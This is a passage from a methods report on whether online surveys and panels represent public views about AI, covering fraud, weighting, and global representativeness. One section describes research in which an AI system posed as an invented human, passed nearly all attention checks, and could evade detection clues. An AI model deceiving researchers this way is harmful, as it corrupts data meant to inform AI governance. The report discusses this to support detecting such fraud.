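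Weighting can make this problem worse. Suppose people under 30 are 20 percent of the population but only 100 of 1,000 respondents, so each gets a weight of 2. If 15 of those 100 lied about their age, they are counted as 30 people. Weighting methods assume that respondents have described themselves correctly, and Pew saw little reason to expect them to work on opt-in samples until researchers get better at detecting false answers.

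False answers probably do not explain the whole error. Even if all the 8 percent who said yes so often were lying, they could have added at most 8 points to any one result, half the average error on food stamps. Other people may have lied more selectively, but people with low incomes also have more reason to take paid surveys, and most of Pew's 2016 samples had too many of them. That study's opt-in samples were off by an average of 9.6 points even for people aged 65 and over.

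How much harm bogus respondents do depends on how common the true answer is. If 5 percent of a sample says yes regardless and everyone else is truthful, the result will be:

reported share = 0.05 + 0.95 × true share

A view that 2 percent of people hold will then appear to have the support of about 7 percent. A reported figure of 71 percent, like Anthropic's for government involvement in AI, would mean a true figure of about 69.5 percent. Bogus respondents are therefore a much bigger problem for rare views than for common ones. If a survey found that 7 percent of people favored giving AI systems the vote, for instance, the result might reflect careless answers more than real opinions.

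Jerit and Barabas give an example from 2020, when researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that 39 percent of Americans had done something unsafe to prevent COVID-19, such as ingesting a household cleaner. Other researchers repeated the survey on a different online sample and added questions to catch false answers. Of the people who said they had drunk a cleaner, 88 percent were problematic respondents.

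The 5 percent in the formula is realistic. In a 2020 study of several sources of online respondents, Pew classed 4 to 7 percent as bogus. The proportion can be far higher when a survey recruits and pays members of a rare group. Jerit and Barabas cite a survey for people with army experience in which about 80 percent of respondents had misrepresented their background.

### Answers written by AI

Surveys often include attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer, to catch people who aren't reading. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI system that could complete entire surveys and told it to answer as an invented person. It passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 standard attention checks, and its answers were coherent, like a real person's. Looking for implausible patterns of answers, which can catch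 respondents who say yes to everything, won't catch such a system. Westwood concluded that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent answer came from a human.

Westwood showed that an AI system could do this, but he had no precise measure of how often it happens. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that Andrew Gordon and colleagues collected about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies and found that fewer than 1 percent contained text that a human probably had not written. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, the figure was about 16 percent of 400 responses. Gordon suspects that older, cruder programs produced most of the suspect Mechanical Turk responses, because the answers were poor, whereas the AI chatbots his team tested did better than humans on nearly all measures.

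This is the most direct evidence so far on how common the problem is, but it comes from an interested party. Gordon works for Prolific, which paid for the research and supplied the detection tool, and outside researchers can't examine the tool. Westwood, who declined to take part, raised both objections. In a trial, the tool flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI systems and none of the 124 completed by humans. That is a strong result, but a tool that misses 1 percent of AI-completed surveys would have more than one chance in four of catching all 125. The trial also does not show how the tool would do against a system designed to evade it. The study used participants with good records on their platforms, so it is weaker evidence about newcomers.

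Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that Westwood's result is much narrower than his paper's title suggests. To do damage on a managed panel, an AI system would need to do more than complete a survey after a person has given it the link. It would also have to open an account, build a believable history and keep taking surveys without the company noticing. They write that nobody has shown this happening on a large scale. Gordon is one of the five authors, another used to advise Prolific, and the journal that published Westwood's study rejected the reply. The distinction is still useful, and Westwood's experiment did not test whether his system could stay on a panel undetected.

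Estimates of overall fraud are much higher. NORC's *Fraudulent respondents and bots in nonprobability surveys* (2026) cites rates of 15 to 30 percent across the market research industry, and some studies that recruited people through social media found that about 95 percent of responses were fake. NORC too has an interest in the matter, because it runs a probability-based panel and recommends that researchers use such panels. These figures are compatible with Gordon's because they include human fraud and simple programs, and many come from surveys open to anyone with the link, whereas a company like YouGov knows at least something about its respondents.

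A more ordinary form of the problem is already common. In a 2024 sample from Prolific, 34 percent of participants said they had used AI to help answer open-ended questions. Some did so to express themselves better, according to NORC, but AI-assisted answers tend to be more alike than answers people write unaided. This could matter a good deal for research on public values for AI, because PRISM asked people to describe in their own words how an AI model should behave, and OpenAI asked participants to explain their rankings. If participants have a chatbot write their answers, developers may mistake its output for public opinion.

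No single check seems to work against all of this. Attention checks may no longer reliably separate people from AI systems, according to *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control in Online Surveys* (2026). *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) used three real surveys to test software that looks for AI-written text. The software easily spotted simple uses of AI, but it did little better than guessing when an AI system imitated a whole respondent. A method that combined several clues from respondents' behavior did better, raising a standard accuracy score by an average of 0.14, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Combining clues matters because AI systems can be told to avoid any one of them.

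*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found in experiments that telling people not to use AI had relatively little effect, but still recommends doing so, along with asking participants whether they used it, recording their keystrokes and including open-ended attention checks. AI systems in these experiments often admitted being AI and refused surveys meant for humans, whereas Westwood's system, which he had instructed to pass as a person, did not. Asking about AI use may therefore catch participants who casually hand the survey to an AI system, but it is unlikely to stop a determined fraudster.

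NORC warns that stricter checks can also exclude real people who have poor internet connections or little experience with computers. Excluding them could bias a survey about AI, since their views may differ from those of people who pass easily.

### From facts to values

These tests mostly cover facts about people's lives and behavior, whereas no official record shows what Americans want from AI. Pew Research Center warns that political attitudes are only weakly related to many of its benchmarks. A sample with an average error of 8 points on those benchmarks would not necessarily be 8 points off on attitudes toward immigration or AI.

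The error on values could be smaller. Opt-in samples were accurate on the 2020 vote, which is closer to an attitude than receiving food stamps is. In 2016, all nine samples also showed the same broad political patterns, such as the wide gap between the parties over the role of government. But their estimates of some opinions differed. The share of Republicans who thought government was doing too many things better left to businesses and individuals was 64 percent in one sample and 82 percent in another. That gap is probably too large to be due to chance alone, and the question is fairly similar to asking whether government should be involved in AI.

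Opt-in samples in Pew's 2021 comparison were off by an average of 5.8 points. If Anthropic's results were off by that much, the 71 percent who want government involved in AI would still be a clear majority, but the 52 percent on child safety could become a minority of 46 percent. The actual error might be larger or smaller.

Researchers could include a few benchmark questions in a survey about AI. If 8 percent of respondents claimed to have received three or more government benefits, that would be good evidence of false answers, and the researchers could recheck the rest of the data. Passing such a test would be less informative, because a panel that measures smoking accurately could still mismeasure views on AI. In the study by Murray-Watters and colleagues, companies whose samples gave accurate estimates for one outcome often gave poor estimates for another.

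## Does a demographic match make a sample match on values about AI?

A sample that matches the population on demographics doesn't necessarily match it on values about AI. Demographic weights can't correct a sample that draws mostly on the people in each group who like technology. There is some evidence that people who volunteer for surveys are more comfortable with AI than people who don't, though nobody has measured the difference well.

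Researchers often treat a demographic match as enough to make a sample representative. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, surveyed 1,330 American adults from an opt-in panel in May 2024. They acknowledge that it was not a probability sample but call it "nationally representative" because it matched census figures on age, gender, education, region and race. Their results give a reason to doubt that matching on these traits is enough.

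### How much demographics explain

Palm and colleagues asked people to rate their support for the further development of AI on a seven-point scale, and estimated how each trait was related to that rating with the other traits held constant. People who had used a tool such as ChatGPT scored 0.86 points higher than those who had not. Women scored 0.36 points lower than men, each step up in education added 0.08 points, and being white made no difference. Each extra point of trust in science, also on a seven-point scale, added 0.22 points, or 1.3 points between the least and the most trusting.

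The sample was not balanced on AI use or trust in science. A panel with too many ChatGPT users could match the census on all five traits and still be too favorable to AI. The study can't show whether this happened. It also can't show whether using AI makes people like it or people who like it are quicker to use it.

Demographics matter somewhat. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier research, found that younger people, men and people with more education tend to be more positive about AI, so weighting would help a sample with too many young male graduates. But the review also found more positive attitudes among people interested in science and people with practical experience of AI. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) adds trust in government, science and the media to these non-demographic factors.

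A much larger study suggests that even a detailed profile reveals little about a person's view of AI. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) used provisional World Values Survey data on 40,960 people in 24 countries, including the United States. They sorted people into 11 groups using 243 pieces of information about their values and social position, none of it about AI. The share who thought AI was good for humanity rather than bad ranged from 49 to 62 percent across the groups. Group membership accounted for only 0.7 percent of the variation in these answers.

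If a sample had 10 percentage points too many people from the most favorable group and 10 too few from the least favorable, it would overstate support for AI by only 1.3 points. Fixing the mix of groups would correct only that error, and the estimate would still be too high if AI's supporters in every group were more willing than others to take surveys.

Flanders and Nungsari also built a statistical model that predicted people's views of AI from their answers to individual questions. Given one person who thought AI was good and one who thought it was bad, the model correctly identified which was which about 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The best predictor was whether people thought science and technology made the world better, and it was among the leading predictors in every country. The paper has not been peer reviewed, but on this point it agrees with Palm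 and colleagues. YouGov did not use faith in science to weight Anthropic's survey.

### Quotas for citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, usually chosen partly by lot, who meet to discuss a public issue. Organizers use quotas to make the group resemble the public. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such quotas also give an assembly the right mix of views on climate change.

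They started with a pool of 1,151 people in the United Kingdom, recruited through Prolific, who had said how concerned they were about climate change: very, fairly, not very or not at all. A computer then drew 250 simulated panels of 40 people under each of several sets of quotas. The demographic quotas covered gender, age, type of area, ethnicity, disability, education and region. For each panel, the researchers calculated its distance from the pool:

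distance = ½ × Σ |panel share − pool share|

The sum covers the four levels of concern. A distance of 0.1 means that 10 percent of the panel, or four people out of 40, would have to change their level of concern to match the pool.

| Quotas | Average distance from the pool | Equivalent number of people out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None, random draw | 0.0939 | 3.8 |
| Seven demographic traits | 0.0945 | 3.8 |
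| Demographics and political party | 0.0910 | 3.6 |
| Demographics, party and climate concern | 0.0353 | 1.4 |

Demographic quotas did no better than a random draw, and adding party to the quotas barely helped. Party and climate concern had a correlation of 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, so party accounted for very roughly 7 percent of the variation in concern (0.26 squared). Fixing the party mix should therefore reduce the chance error by only 3 or 4 percent, which is about what happened.

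The distances don't apply to a survey like Anthropic's. Kalayci and colleagues compared each panel with the pool it came from, not with the British public, so a random draw had no bias. Its distance of 0.0939 came from chance error in a sample of only 40 people. In a random sample of 1,000 people, this error would be about 0.02, and in a sample of 52,000 it would be almost zero. The experiment also can't show whether the people on Prolific had the same views on climate as other Britons, which is the more important question for an opt-in panel.

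The weakness of party as a proxy does carry over. If people who worry about climate change were slightly more likely to join a panel, whatever their party, weighting on party would remove only about 7 percent of the resulting bias, for the same reason that party quotas did so little here. Party is probably an even weaker proxy for views on AI. In Anthropic's survey, the 11-point gap between Democrats and Republicans on government involvement accounts for less than 2 percent of the variation in answers.

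Quotas on climate concern worked well because the researchers knew exactly how concerned the pool was. An AI developer could set a similar quota on attitudes to AI only if it already knew how those attitudes were distributed among the public.

Kalayci and colleagues also asked people which of two invented assembly members would represent them better. Sharing a party or a level of climate concern generally mattered more than sharing a demographic trait. This suggests that people would not feel well represented by a panel that resembled them only in age and education. However, respondents were choosing between individuals, not judging a whole panel. One respondent said that ethnicity, gender and disability mattered for including those groups, but not for choosing one's own representative.

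### Do people who like AI take more surveys?

Demographics are a weak proxy for people's views on AI, but this matters only if those views affect whether people take part. The evidence that they do comes from several small or indirect comparisons.

*Digital Technologies and Sampling* (2025), from the social science institute GESIS, compares two German samples from 2023. GESIS recruited 1,768 people through advertisements on Meta's platforms and 800 from ALLBUS, a national survey that selects people at random. Regular ChatGPT use was twice as common in the advertisement sample. The two samples differed by an average of 37 percent across the answer options on ChatGPT use, and by an average of 15 percent on four statements about AI, such as that it makes life better.

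These are relative differences, so if 10 percent of one sample and 5 percent of the other gave an answer, that would count as a 100 percent difference. Rare answers can therefore raise the average a lot, which may partly explain the higher figure on ChatGPT use. Still, the comparison is modestly encouraging for surveys of values, because a sample with far too many ChatGPT users was much less unusual in its opinions. GESIS does not mention adjusting the samples for age or education, so ordinary weighting might have removed some of the difference in both ChatGPT use and opinions.

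Companies' panels also seem to differ from one another. EMI's *From I've Heard of That to I Use It* reports that ChatGPT use among American consumers ranged from 36 percent on one panel to 71 percent on another. Some of the gap may be demographic, and EMI has an interest in showing that single panels are unreliable because it sells samples that combine several. But the gap is large, and a developer that chose one of these panels would have had no obvious way to know whether its members used AI unusually often.

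The most direct evidence on attitudes comes from *Hybrid Panels* (Romberg, Gummer and colleagues, 2026), which asked 1,201 Prolific participants in Germany whether they would join an ordinary survey panel or a hybrid one, in which AI might help them answer questions or answer in their place. Eighty-three percent said they would probably join the ordinary panel, and 69 percent said so of the hybrid one. Those likely to join the hybrid panel scored 3.63 on a measure of attitudes to AI, compared with 3.13 for the others.

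If everyone had acted on their answer, the hybrid panel's average would have been about 0.15 points more favorable than the whole group's, or roughly a fifth of a standard deviation. Education quotas would not have helped, because willing and unwilling people had similar education levels. Gender quotas might have helped a little, since the willing group included more men.

This probably overstates the effect on an ordinary survey, because someone who dislikes AI has a good reason to avoid a panel where AI might answer for them, and because people don't always do what they say they will. But everyone in the study had already joined Prolific, so it could not detect any difference between Prolific's members and people who would never join. A survey that announces AI as its topic might still put off some of the same people, though inviting panelists without naming the topic would avoid some of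 this.

In 2023, OpenAI gave $100,000 to each of 10 teams to develop ways for the public to help govern AI. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), some teams found that participants recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimistic participants tended to be more enthusiastic about how AI models behaved. OpenAI gives no figures, so we can't tell how large the difference was or whether demographic weights would have removed it. Most teams also had serious trouble recruiting people with little access to digital technology.

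Survey researchers noticed a similar problem long before ChatGPT. Opt-in samples tended to include more *early adopters* (people who take up new products before most others do) than random samples. The pattern held across demographic groups, so demographic weights would not have removed it. In *Calibrating Non-Probability Internet Samples with Probability Samples Using Early Adopter Characteristics*, DiSogra, Cobb and colleagues (2011) proposed correcting for early adoption directly.

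Having too many early adopters could well bias a survey about AI. Anthropic reports that nearly two-thirds of people who use AI daily both at work and at home describe themselves as early adopters or people who experiment with new technology, compared with 30 percent of the general public. These heavy users were less worried than the public about every harm listed, and Anthropic suspects that this reflects the outlook of early adopters rather than the effects of using AI. If so, a panel with too many early adopters would understate worry about AI even if it had the right share of AI users.

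### How large could the error be?

The rough calculation made earlier for worry about job loss can be applied to any group and any question:

shift = surplus share × difference in opinion

When a sample has too many people from one group, the error in the overall figure is the group's excess share of the sample multiplied by the difference between its answers and those of the people it replaced. In Anthropic's survey, 46 percent of people who use AI daily at work worried about becoming dependent on it, compared with 62 percent of those who never use it at work. If the sample had 10 percentage points too many daily users and 10 too few people who never use AI at work, the national figure would be too low by 0.10 × 16, or 1.6 points. The true figure would be about 58 percent instead of the reported 56.

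A panel with too many AI users would therefore understate this worry, and correcting the surplus would strengthen the finding that most Americans share it. The true figure could be below 50 percent only if the panel had about 38 percentage points too *few* daily users, which seems very unlikely for an online panel.

The result on government involvement is even less sensitive to the share of heavy AI users. People who use AI every day at work and at home make up about 6 percent of the weighted sample, and 74 percent of them supported government involvement, compared with 71 percent of everyone. If their true share were 16 percent, the national figure would rise by only about 0.3 points.

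Larger differences in AI use between panels could affect results more. The two most different panels in EMI's comparison were 35 points apart on ChatGPT use. If users and non-users differed by 16 points on some question, as daily users and non-users do on dependency, the difference in ChatGPT use alone would put the two panels 5.6 points apart on that question.

The same calculation can be done with a value instead of a habit. In a group of 10 mostly secular countries that includes the United States, Flanders and Nungsari estimate that people who are one standard deviation more optimistic about science are about 14 percentage points more likely to view AI favorably. A sample whose average optimism was a fifth of a standard deviation too high would overstate favorable views of AI by almost 3 points. Nobody has shown that YouGov's panel is skewed by that amount, but demographic weights would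 not reliably correct such a skew.

The calculation for AI use tests only whether the sample has too many or too few AI users, not whether the users on the panel think like other users. Suppose people who worry about dependency are 20 percent less likely to take part than people who don't, regardless of how much they use AI. The true figure would then be about 61 percent, not 56. This modest difference in participation would cause more than three times as much error as the 10-point surplus of daily users, and it would not show up in Anthropic's published breakdowns by AI use.

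### Weighting on past vote, AI use or trust

Survey companies can weight on more than demographics, and YouGov sometimes does. In May 2026, CBS News (2026) and YouGov polled 2,064 Americans about AI. They weighted the sample on gender, age, race and education, as YouGov did for Anthropic, and also on vote in the 2024 presidential election. The target for past vote is reliable because officials count the votes.

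How much it helps to match a sample on politics depends on the question. If Anthropic's sample had included ten points too many Democrats and ten points too few Republicans, its figure for government involvement would have risen by only 1.1 points, because the parties differ by 11 points. CBS News asked whether government policy would make sure that people use AI appropriately. Two-thirds of Americans thought it would not, but Republicans were divided, with a Republican president in office. The balance of voters could matter considerably for a question like that, but it probably matters very little for a question about whether AI should help cure diseases.

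Weighting on past vote also can't correct an excess of AI enthusiasts if they are spread evenly across the parties. Pew Research Center tested weighting on several political variables, including party and ideology, but mainly checked whether they brought opt-in samples closer to 24 benchmarks from high-quality federal surveys. A closer match on those benchmarks is weak evidence that a sample represents opinions about AI.

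Adjusting for AI use seems more relevant, and there are now figures that could serve as targets. Pew Research Center (2026) found in a probability-based survey that about half of American adults use AI chatbots, including roughly a quarter who use them daily. In the experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), only 4.5 percent of the 2,012 participants never used an AI assistant. The comparison is loose because the questions differed and the sample was not balanced to resemble a general population, but it illustrates how much participants in an AI study can differ from American adults.

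The target would have to come from the same question the panel answers. Anthropic asked separately about AI use at work and in personal life, so it couldn't use Pew's chatbot figure as is. The target would also have to be recent. The share of Americans who had heard nothing at all about AI fell from 15 percent in December 2022 to 3 percent in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center, and chatbot use has risen substantially since the summer of 2024.

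Weighting to an imperfect target can still reduce error. Suppose that half the public uses AI but 70 percent of a panel does, and that users and non-users differ by 16 points on some question. The unadjusted result will be off by 3.2 points. If the analyst weights to a target of 55 percent, which is 5 points too high, the error falls to 0.8 points. Weighting helps much less if people joined the panel because they like AI rather than because they use it, as in the earlier example of selective joining.

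A survey company could adjust for attitudes more directly by weighting on trust in institutions or optimism about science. Weighting on these general attitudes is less circular than weighting on views about AI, because the survey can still find that people who trust science distrust AI. The *Encipher Hybrid White Paper*, from the survey company SSRS, describes a bank of about 40 questions for this purpose, on subjects that include technology use, trust, privacy and attitudes to science. SSRS chooses questions from the bank to suit each study's topic. It says experiments have shown that these questions strongly predict how random and opt-in samples differ, but it sells the method. Census figures also do not supply the weighting targets for these questions.

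### Using a random sample alongside the panel

The targets for such questions usually have to come from a probability sample. In the method that DiSogra and colleagues proposed, a company asks a random sample and a group of volunteers the same questions about early adoption. It weights the random sample to match the census and estimates the population's share of early adopters from it. It then adds the volunteers to make the sample larger, and corrects the combined sample by weighting it to match both the census figures and that estimate.

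Combining samples does not by itself remove the bias. If volunteers supply half of the combined weight and their answers are 6 points too favorable to AI, the combined result will be 3 points too favorable unless the weights correct it. *The Accuracy of Measurements with Probability and Nonprobability Survey Samples*, by MacInnis and colleagues, found that even after demographic weighting, combined samples were less accurate than random samples alone, though more accurate than opt-in samples. Weighting on early adoption or trust might still give better results, and that would be the main reason to combine the samples.

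A target taken from a survey is also an estimate. If the random sample has 1,000 people, its figure for AI use could easily be off by 3 points by chance, and treating that figure as exact would make the final result look more precise than it is. Some statistical methods account for this error. *Calibrating non-probability surveys to estimated control totals using LASSO* applies one to polls of SurveyMonkey users on 19 elections in 2014.

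A developer could instead keep the samples separate and ask both the same questions about AI. This is probably the most useful check available, because it compares the answers themselves. If Anthropic had asked a random sample of 1,000 people its question about child safety, a result of 45 percent would have been good evidence of a problem with the panel's 52 percent. A result of 50 percent would have been inconclusive, since the random sample would have a margin of error of at least 3 points. Detecting a bias of 1.6 points with reasonable confidence would take several thousand people, but a small sample would be enough to rule out the largest errors.

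Nonresponse could bias the random sample too. Pew Research Center's survey on AI chatbots, for example, had a cumulative response rate of 3 percent. If people who dislike AI are more likely to turn down a random invitation, the two samples could agree and both be wrong. Their agreement would still be better evidence than a close match to the census.

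## Can one panel represent the whole world?

No panel has yet come close to matching the world's population in detail. Global Dialogues, the Collective Intelligence Project's recurring international survey, matches the world's mix of men and women almost exactly and its mix of continents roughly, but it matches the mix of countries much less closely. Because it runs online, it also misses the 2 billion people who do not use the internet. But a developer must first decide whether the world's population is the right one to match.

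### Choosing whose views to count

A company with a chatbot could try to represent its users, the residents of one country, everyone alive, or the people AI affects most. It can't use statistics to decide which group it should represent, and the choice can change the panel's results.

Users have an obvious claim to be represented, because they live with the model's behavior. The company can also reach them easily. Anthropic, for example, interviewed Claude users in 159 countries. Outside researchers find it harder to reach users because they don't know who they are. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) collected chat histories from ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, recruited through Clickworker, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The Indian participants were 77 percent male, with an average age of 28, while 55 percent of the Brazilian participants were women. The paper suggests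 that such differences reflect both who works on Clickworker and who adopts new technology. Without a reliable count of ChatGPT's Indian users, nobody can tell whether 77 percent is too high.

A country's residents are easier to define, since most countries have a census. But a model that follows the wishes of Americans will also answer people in Nigeria, whom the panel did not include.

The people AI affects most are the hardest group to sample. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024), a critique of surveys about AI, points out that those most at risk of being marginalized by AI may never have used it. A job applicant rejected by a company's software might not know that AI was involved. No census counts such people, and to count them, someone would have to decide how much harm makes a person "affected".

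When the Collective Intelligence Project launched Global Dialogues, it complained that decisions about AI are left by default to a small percentage of the people they are likely to affect. But the Global Dialogues sample is meant to mirror the world's population, so a person barely affected by AI counts as much as one who has lost a job to it.

Even "the world" can mean two things. Suppose that a survey interviews 1,000 people in India, which has 1.4 billion inhabitants, and 1,000 in Singapore, which has 5.8 million. If 70 percent of the Indians and 30 percent of the Singaporeans want chatbots to avoid politics, the "global" figure depends on what the analyst counts:

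| What counts equally | India's share of the result | Singapore's share of the result | Share who want chatbots to avoid politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| People | 99.6% | 0.4% | 69.8% |

Both figures are correct. Counting countries equally makes sense for describing how opinion varies between places that each make their own laws, while counting people equally makes sense if everyone has the same claim on how a model behaves. It would be wrong to pool the 2,000 interviews without weights and report that half of all *people* in the two countries want chatbots to avoid politics.

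The choice matters in practice because the answers may become a standard for judging models. Agnew, the research director of the Collective Intelligence Project, writes that the organization uses views from Global Dialogues as "ground truth" for evaluating models. A model that matched the 70 percent figure would look wrong if the 50 percent figure were the standard.

A survey that interviewed people in proportion to population would include only about 8 Singaporeans among its 2,000 respondents, too few to draw conclusions about Singapore. One compromise is to make each country's share of the sample proportional to the square root of its population. Singapore would then have about 120 respondents, with a margin of error of roughly 9 points. The analyst could still weight the answers so that every person counted equally.

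### The Global Representativeness Index

That compromise comes from *The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield and Konya, 2026), which also proposes a way to score how closely a sample's demographics match the world's. By default, the index counts people equally, which Hadfield and Konya call a defensible choice but not the only one. They note that a survey on AI governance might reasonably give more weight to countries with more AI capability or regulatory influence, which would make the United States and China count for much more.

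The index (GRI) starts from the distance that Kalayci and colleagues used to compare citizens' assemblies with the pool they came from, and subtracts it from one:

GRI = 1 − ½ × Σ |p − q|

Here p is a group's share of the sample and q is its share of the population. A perfect match scores 1, and a sample that shares no groups with the population scores 0.

Consider two invented samples of 1,000 people from a world with three regions:

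| Region | Population | Sample A | Sample B |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| South | 25% | 30% | 19% |
| West | 15% | 30% | 1% |

In sample A, the differences are 20, 5 and 15 percentage points. They add up to 40, and half of that is 20, so the score is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. A fifth of the respondents would have to be replaced by people from another region for the score to reach 1. In sample B, the differences are 20, 6 and 14 points, which also add up to 40, so it scores 0.80 too.

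But sample B is much less useful because it has only 10 people from the West, each of whom would need a weight of 15. After weighting, sample A would be about as precise as a simple random sample of 845 people, and sample B as one of 330. The index counts a surplus and a shortage as equally bad, but weighting can reduce a surplus with little loss of precision, while making up for a shortage requires giving large weights to a few people's answers. Hadfield and Konya therefore recommend that surveys report the effective sample size alongside the index.

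They applied the index to seven waves of Global Dialogues, each with about 1,000 participants. The table gives average scores from their paper and effective sample sizes from the Collective Intelligence Project's results page, which averages a slightly different set of waves:

| Groups compared | Average score | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.99 | 1,083 |
| Continent | 0.83 | 965 |
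| Country | 0.60 | Not given |
| Country and religion | 0.50 | 241 |
| Country and urban or rural residence | 0.42 | 102 |
| Country, gender and age together | 0.34 | 189 |

The score of 0.34 is better than it sounds, because no sample of 1,000 people could score 1. Country, gender and age together make 2,699 groups, so most groups would have either no respondent or too large a share of the sample. In simulations that distributed 1,000 people among the groups as well as possible, the average score was 0.79, so Global Dialogues reached about 43 percent of what was possible in principle. Doubling the sample to 2,000 raised the average only to 0.87. Real surveys can't choose participants so freely, and even a random sample of everyone alive would usually score below 0.79, since chance would put too many people in some groups and too few in others.

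Sample size doesn't explain the other low scores. With 1,000 people, a survey could score about 0.94 on country and religion and 0.95 on country and urban or rural residence, but Global Dialogues scored 0.50 and 0.42. Outdated population figures may explain a little of the gap. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Methodology*, the religious data date from 2010 and the urban and rural data from 2018.

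The way Global Dialogues recruits participants is probably a larger part of the explanation. *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development* (Banks, 2025), a case study from the recruitment company Prolific, describes regional quotas based on population, so if 8.5 percent of the world's people live in Southeast Asia, 8.5 percent of the sample should come from there. In regions with many available participants, Prolific also balances the sample by sex and country. Elsewhere it admits people from any country in the region on a first-come, first-served basis. One country with many keen participants could then fill most of a region's quota, leaving the sample balanced by continent but not by country. Banks calls the resulting sample "genuinely globally representative", which fairly describes its gender mix but not its mix of countries.

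An effective sample of 189 people has a margin of error of about 7 points, compared with 3 for a simple random sample of 1,000. The effective sample is so small partly because the weights are uneven, with an average design effect of about 3, and partly because Hadfield and Konya reduce it further when the groups in the sample don't fully match those in the population figures. A 7-point margin is narrow enough to tell a large majority from a small minority, but too wide to detect most shifts in world opinion from one survey to the next.

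### Why large random surveys score even lower

The World Values Survey, an academic project that has run since 1981, used probability sampling and interviewed an average of about 57,600 people per wave. Yet it scored only 0.20 on country, gender and age, well below Global Dialogues, because it covered fewer countries (about 40 per wave, compared with 59) and interviewed about as many people in small countries as in large ones.

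The index can also be calculated by taking the smaller of each group's share of the sample and its share of the population, then adding these values across all groups. A country with no respondents therefore adds nothing to the score. If a survey omits countries with 40 percent of the world's people, it can't score above 0.60, however many people it interviews elsewhere.

Surveying the same number of people in every country causes a similar loss. In a survey with 1,000 respondents in each of 40 countries, each country supplies 2.5 percent of the sample. India has about 17 percent of the world's population but can add only 0.025 to the score. Singapore has about 0.07 percent, so almost all of its respondents count as surplus.

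Pew Research Center's international survey in spring 2024 used this design in 35 countries. It scored only 0.56 on country, even though the Collective Intelligence Project compared it with the combined population of those 35 countries rather than with the whole world. Pew had good reason to accept this imbalance, because a thousand interviews in each country allow comparisons between countries, and weights can correct the balance in any combined figure.

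The score also depends heavily on the population with which the analyst compares the sample. Afrobarometer, a survey network in 39 African countries, averaged 0.81 across 13 sets of groups when the project compared it with those countries. The same interviews would have scored about 0.35 if the project had compared them with the whole world.

A survey can therefore score low and still be accurate. The World Values Survey had an effective sample of 5,695, compared with 189 for Global Dialogues by the same measure. It also selected people at random within each country, while Global Dialogues relied on volunteers. The project's results page nevertheless presents Global Dialogues' higher scores as evidence that "deliberate design outperforms convenience sampling". This is misleading because the World Values Survey, which it uses for the comparison, isn't a convenience sample.

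Hadfield and Konya write that the index measures only who is in the sample before weighting, not how accurate the results are afterwards. Results from a low-scoring sample can be unbiased if suitable weights correct it, while a high score doesn't rule out bias if the people who take part differ from others in the same demographic group.

Global Dialogues may have this second problem. Banks reports from its first three rounds that about half of people use AI daily by choice and that 71 percent feel it has already made their lives better. For half the world's population to use AI daily, about two-thirds of everyone online would have to. Pew found that only about a quarter of US adults used chatbots daily in 2026. The questions differ, and "AI" covers more than chatbots, but the participants probably use AI more than the people they are supposed to represent, a difference that a perfect score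 on country, gender and age would not reveal.

### People whom panels do not reach

About 76 percent of the world's population uses the internet, according to the United Nations agency for digital technologies (ITU, 2026). The remaining 2 billion people are concentrated in poorer and more rural places. Internet use is 93 percent in high-income countries but only 32 percent in low-income ones. It is 82 percent among city dwellers and 63 percent among rural residents. The gap between men (79 percent) and women (74 percent) is smaller.

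Suppose that 60 percent of people online and 40 percent of people offline want their government to promote AI. An otherwise perfect online survey would report 60 percent, while the true figure for the world would be about 55 percent. In a low-income country with 32 percent of people online, the true figure would be about 46 percent, so the survey would report majority support where only a minority is in favor. The error is largest in countries with the fewest people online, which are the countries that people running global projects most want to hear from.

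Giving rural respondents extra weight may not make up for the people an online panel misses, since a farmer who does paid surveys on a smartphone may have little in common with a neighbor who has never owned one. Internet access seems especially likely to matter for a question about AI.

Panels miss many internet users too. Prolific says it accepts participants from most members of the OECD, a group of mainly wealthy countries, plus Croatia and South Africa. It may put residents of other countries on a waiting list. Prolific made special arrangements for Global Dialogues to recruit in places it did not normally cover, but a researcher who uses the ordinary service will get a much narrower sample.

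The number of countries in a project's description can also mislead. PRISM, the dataset on how people want AI models to behave, has participants born in 75 countries, but *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) shows that they lived in only 38 when they took part. Nine were born in India, four in China and one in Kenya, but no participant lived in any of those countries. China and India have more than a third of the world's population between them, so even a perfect allocation of participants among the other countries would score less than about 0.65 on country of residence.

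Emigrants can add a useful perspective, but someone who left India for London isn't a substitute for someone who stayed. *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up study, included 530 people living in 32 countries, but almost half were in the United Kingdom or the United States, and again nobody was in India or China.

Language narrows the sample further. PRISM's participants all spoke English, and OpenAI's 2025 study required participants to read English. Global Dialogues offers seven languages, which is a considerable improvement but still excludes anyone who isn't comfortable in at least one of them. In a country where only educated people speak any of the seven, a quota for women aged 55 and over would be filled only by educated women.

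### Does a question mean the same thing in every language?

Even if a survey reached everyone, its questions would still have to mean the same thing to all of them. Questions about AI are hard to translate because they rely on vague words such as "safe", "fair" and "beneficial". In *Global AI Dialogues*, for example, participants in Nigeria and Japan had different ideas of what would make AI in education "accessible".

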